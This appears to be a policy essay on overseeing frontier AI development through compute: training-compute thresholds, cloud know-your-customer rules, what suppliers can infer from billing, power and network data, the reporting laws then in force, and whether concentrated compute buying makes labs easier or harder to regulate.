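Heim and colleagues gave a much higher figure for 10²⁶ operations, about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. Part of the difference probably comes from the type of arithmetic, because an H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as the 16-bit ones that were usual in 2024. For a lab using 16-bit arithmetic, the times, compute and costs in the table would double.

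Even then, 10²⁶ operations is no longer a rare amount of compute. The world had about 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025, enough for almost 1,000 such 90-day runs at once if all the chips had been free and suitably connected.

On December 4, Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

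The disclosure worried some people who want international agreements to limit AI development. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, pointed to a proposal called Plan A, under which labs could safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs less compute than the plan assumed, smaller clusters that nobody monitors could become dangerous much sooner. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so its largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

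Anthropic favors a lower threshold. It called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish said the change could affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. The disclosure is more credible because Anthropic was arguing for a rule that would cover more of its own models.

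But a lower threshold would also cover many models that are far from the frontier. A run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million, so a well-funded startup could afford several. A law can exempt companies with little revenue, but it would then miss a small company with an unusually dangerous model. Egan and Heim expected the threshold to need regular review as training became more efficient, but no single number can separate frontier models from the rest if efficiency varies widely between labs.

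A better defence of the first claim is that labs need far more compute than their final training runs use. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost less than 1% of that. Much of the rest goes on experiments, which labs use to find the more efficient methods. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

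Very large compute is therefore still a good sign of which companies are advancing the frontier, though it doesn't show which of their models are most capable. This sign would weaken if the methods spread, because other companies could then copy them without paying for the experiments.

### Half of the largest labs' compute has no outside supplier

It is still mostly true that OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute from few suppliers. Three companies account for about 94% of the value of OpenAI's signed contracts, and few others could deliver tens of thousands of connected chips. Egan and Heim note that customers negotiate orders of this size with a sales team, so the supplier already knows who is buying.

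An identity check adds little when the customer is OpenAI. It is more useful when the customer is an unknown company or one that hides its owners. Concentrated buying helps expose such companies in one way, because a new customer asking for as much compute as a frontier lab would stand out.

A bigger gap is that Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI mostly use chips that their parent companies own. At the end of 2025, about half of the five frontier labs' compute came from outside suppliers. The other half came from the developer's own company, so a rule requiring suppliers to report on developers would have Google, for example, reporting on itself.

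Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to compute that a company uses internally. Because such a company has an incentive to hide problems, they suggest protecting whistleblowers and letting regulators inspect data centers directly. Financial regulators face a similar difficulty with corporations that own banks. Egan and Heim thought the US government would probably need new legal authority to cover in-house compute.

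Even outside suppliers may not be independent of the labs. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that a supplier with close financial ties to a lab could gain from helping it file false reports. Those ties have since grown, and Amazon and Microsoft are now investors in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Labs have also started to rent compute through arrangements that differ from the usual cloud service. Under Anthropic Direct, one company runs the building and another leases out the chips. A rule that applied only to "cloud companies" might miss both. Heim and colleagues focus on whoever owns and operates the data center, which would cover the company running the building. Egan and Heim leave room to include hardware suppliers.

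Resale also hides some users. A neocloud that rents chips to Microsoft knows that Microsoft is paying, but it may not know which of Microsoft's customers is using them. Egan and Heim propose that suppliers investigate such arrangements. When a lab uses several suppliers, each supplier's report covers only part of the lab's compute, so a regulator would need to combine the reports.

### What a supplier can tell about its customers' work

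For billing and maintenance, cloud companies already collect much of the data a regulator would want. Heim and colleagues interviewed six of them between October 2023 and February 2024 and read the privacy policies of several.

| Data | What it helps to show | Do suppliers have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip types and hours on the bill | the most compute the customer could have used | yes |
| Power use and traffic between servers | how hard the chips are working, and whether they are working together | yes |
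| Activity inside each chip | a closer count of the operations performed | some do |
| Code and training data | which model the customer trained, and on what | no, by design |

Suppose a customer rents 100,000 H100s for 90 days. At full speed the chips could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, so the supplier knows from the bill that no training run on them was larger than that. At 40% of full speed the total would be about 6 × 10²⁶. But the bill would be the same whether the customer used that total to train one model, trained sixty models with 10²⁵ operations each, or answered users' questions the whole time.

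Power and network data can help distinguish clusters pretraining a model from those serving users. In pretraining, when a model learns from an enormous body of text, thousands of chips work at a steady rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little internet traffic. A cluster serving users receives requests and sends answers all day, and its workload rises and falls with demand.

Software can learn to recognise such patterns. Heim and colleagues cite a study in which it distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, using records of more than 3,000 jobs. They doubt the software would do as well in a commercial data center, because in studies like this one, researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of equipment.

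Even 95% accuracy might not be good enough. If a supplier checked 1,000 jobs and ten of them were frontier training runs, a 5% error rate would produce about 50 false alarms and nine or ten correct alarms. The supplier could ask the customer about the flagged jobs, but a regulator would soon lose patience with reports that were mostly wrong.

Reinforcement learning has made training harder to distinguish from inference. In this later stage of training, a model typically produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Producing the answers is inference, so the chips can look as if they are serving users. Heim and colleagues considered large-scale pretraining and inference likely to be recognisable, but warned that the patterns would change as training methods did. Labs now use far more reinforcement learning than they did in early 2024, so a method tested on older training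 runs may not work on current ones.

The privacy risk depends on which data a government asks for. Billing records reveal little that the supplier doesn't already know, and privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect people more than companies. The more serious risk is to commercial secrecy. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic, and a rule that made them study its workloads closely could help them predict when its next model was coming. Heim and colleagues would limit what reaches the government by having suppliers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, but suppliers could still learn more about a rival.

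Foreign customers, such as European companies, might also reasonably worry that records collected for AI safety would not stay with the safety regulator. In 2022, the US government used a surveillance law to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts, according to Heim and colleagues.

Newer chips may eventually reduce this conflict. Some have a protected area that lets a customer prove one fact about its work, such as how much compute a training run used, without showing its code or data. Heim and colleagues found that nobody had yet fully tested this way of checking AI training in commercial use.

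Labs could also publish their own records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its chip-hours by type of work, such as research, serving customers and monitoring its models, and publish the totals after an audit. Dean and Larsen concede that a basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, because companies would be under great pressure to mislabel research. They think extra auditing measures could reduce the error to about 6%.

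Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute. A supplier could check the total in such a disclosure against the bills it sent, but would have much more trouble checking how the compute was divided.

### Who has to report what

The United States came closest to a know-your-customer rule for cloud companies in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed one. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), US cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained large AI models. The proposal didn't cover American customers, so it would have produced no reports about OpenAI or Anthropic. Biden's executive order required US developers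 to report their own large training runs.

The rule appears never to have taken effect. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, it rested on two executive orders, one from 2021 about cyberattacks and Biden's order on AI. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for reporting AI training. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the proposal as not enacted in a version based on a March 2025 copy.

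California's SB 1047 would also have imposed a KYC duty, requiring operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, and to assess whether they intended to train one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing in part that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. Anthropic's disclosure two years later makes that objection look stronger.

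The laws that did pass place duties on developers.

| Law | Who must report | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess the model's risks and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days |
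| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | developers above the same compute and revenue levels | publish a safety framework and tell the state about safety incidents within 72 hours |

The EU law gives a regulator the earliest view of training. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training finishes. The Commission can also apply the stricter duties to a model below the threshold if it judges the model capable enough. It gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026.

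The difference in thresholds matters for Anthropic because a Claude model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be above the EU's threshold but below California's. Under California's SB 53, a company with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a safety framework once it has trained one model above 10²⁶ operations, but it only has to report on the individual models above that threshold. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, outside regulators' scope.

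Congress could replace the state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They are also behind the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026).

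Anthropic circulated its own draft AI safety bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic had promised to revise the draft after similar criticism from safety advocates.

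The November 2026 export rule on remote access from China is the nearest thing to a KYC rule in force, because exporters and overseas data centers now need to know who will use the chips. The licence requirement starts at a very low level, roughly 758 H100s, which would need more than five years to perform 10²⁶ operations at 40% of their peak speed. Exporters must also report licence-free shipments to US-owned companies in Malaysia and four other countries, Morrison Foerster notes. This means the US government will learn more about who uses American chips in Malaysia than about who uses them in Texas.

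A reporting law would also need enforcement. Egan and Heim describe how US regulators did little to enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. AI regulators would start with less expertise than bank regulators had, and would know far less about the technology than the companies they supervised.

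Some customers might also move to countries without such a rule. The largest labs are less likely to do so in the near term, because most of the world's new compute has gone to the United States and nobody could quickly replace it elsewhere.

### Other ways to see what labs are doing

Securities filings such as Anthropic's have so far revealed more about rented compute than any AI law has. Investors can sue over false statements in a filing, so the figures are more reliable than leaks or announcements. But companies write filings to inform investors about their finances, so the filings don't show how much compute each model used.

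Satellites can photograph a data center without the company's cooperation, but the images can't show who is using the chips or whether they are being used to train a model. The images are also much better for finding gigawatt campuses than for finding a single training run. Performing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes 16,000 H100e, which would draw only about 24 megawatts as H100s or 13 megawatts as GB200s. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts in 2023, most of them without AI chips, so a building of that size wouldn't attract attention.

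Legislators could also attach duties to companies instead of models. A law might cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, regardless of which chips it uses or how efficiently it trains. Concentrated buying makes this much easier because the companies above such a threshold are few and well known. OpenAI, for example, spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025, so it would clearly qualify. The law would cover Google and Meta as easily as the labs that rent compute, and it would include models that a company uses only internally.

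If a law covered developers based on how much they spend on AI research, Google and Meta would have some freedom in deciding which spending counts. The law would also miss a company that built a very capable model on a small budget, perhaps by copying methods that larger labs had paid to discover. A sensible law could cover both developers with large research budgets and any model above a compute threshold.

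Evaluators working inside a lab can see things that a cloud company's records would never show. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. Power and billing data could show that a lab had more compute, but not that AI systems were making its researchers faster.

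Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. This is a reasonable compromise while the arrangement is voluntary, but it requires readers to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, which should make that trust easier. A government with a legal right to see the same evidence could rely less on trust, and could use trade secrets without publishing them.

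These sources provide different information, so a regulator would want to combine them. For example, it could use a supplier's bills to confirm that a lab had declared all of its rented compute, while evaluators inside the lab checked what the compute was being used for. Public estimates show that the first check is feasible. Epoch AI could identify Anthropic as the main user of Amazon's Indiana campus without any legal powers, and an agency that could demand the records would learn far more.

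### Is easier oversight worth the concentration?

A regulator can watch a few large companies more closely than many small ones. It can keep staff at each company's offices, learn how the company works and notice when its compute use changes. A safety rule also takes effect faster if five companies have to change their behaviour instead of five hundred.

But large companies are also better at resisting regulation. They have more lawyers and lobbyists than a startup, and more technical knowledge than the agency supervising them. Egan and Heim warn that regulators could come to depend on the industry's expertise and adopt its point of view. Even companies that ask for regulation will try to shape it, as Anthropic did with its draft bill.

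Suppliers' financial dependence on a large buyer can also make that buyer harder to regulate. Suppose a regulator wanted to suspend OpenAI's access to compute for three months because of a dangerous model. The suspension could hurt suppliers that depend on OpenAI, such as Oracle, their lenders, and the wider stock market, so officials might hesitate even if they had the legal power and good evidence. If compute buying were spread over more companies, officials could suspend one with much less economic damage.

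Giving suppliers the power to enforce rules would create a different risk. If Google could halt a customer's training run because it suspected a violation, it would gain new power over Anthropic, which is both a customer and one of its main competitors. It would be safer if suppliers kept records and a public agency decided when to act, with the lab able to appeal. Heim and colleagues also call for clearly separate roles for government and industry. A government could still abuse its control over compute, and that danger is greater if only a few companies supply it.

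New duties could also strengthen the largest suppliers. Amazon can afford a compliance department more easily than a new neocloud can, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the extra cost could keep smaller suppliers out of the market. The effect should be modest if the rules apply only to customers renting enough compute for frontier training, since a supplier that can serve them already spends hundreds of millions of dollars on chips.

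But regulators could oversee frontier training even if buying were less concentrated. FinCEN, the US anti-money-laundering agency, collects reports from banks across the country, and the 2024 federal budget gave it $229 million. OpenAI planned to spend more than that on compute every two days in 2026. A regulator with a similar budget could supervise ten or twenty frontier developers about as well as two, so easier supervision is a weak reason to accept the power that comes with having only two very large buyers. Supervision would become much harder if hundreds of companies could train a dangerous model for $7 million each, and concentration among the largest contracts would not prevent that.
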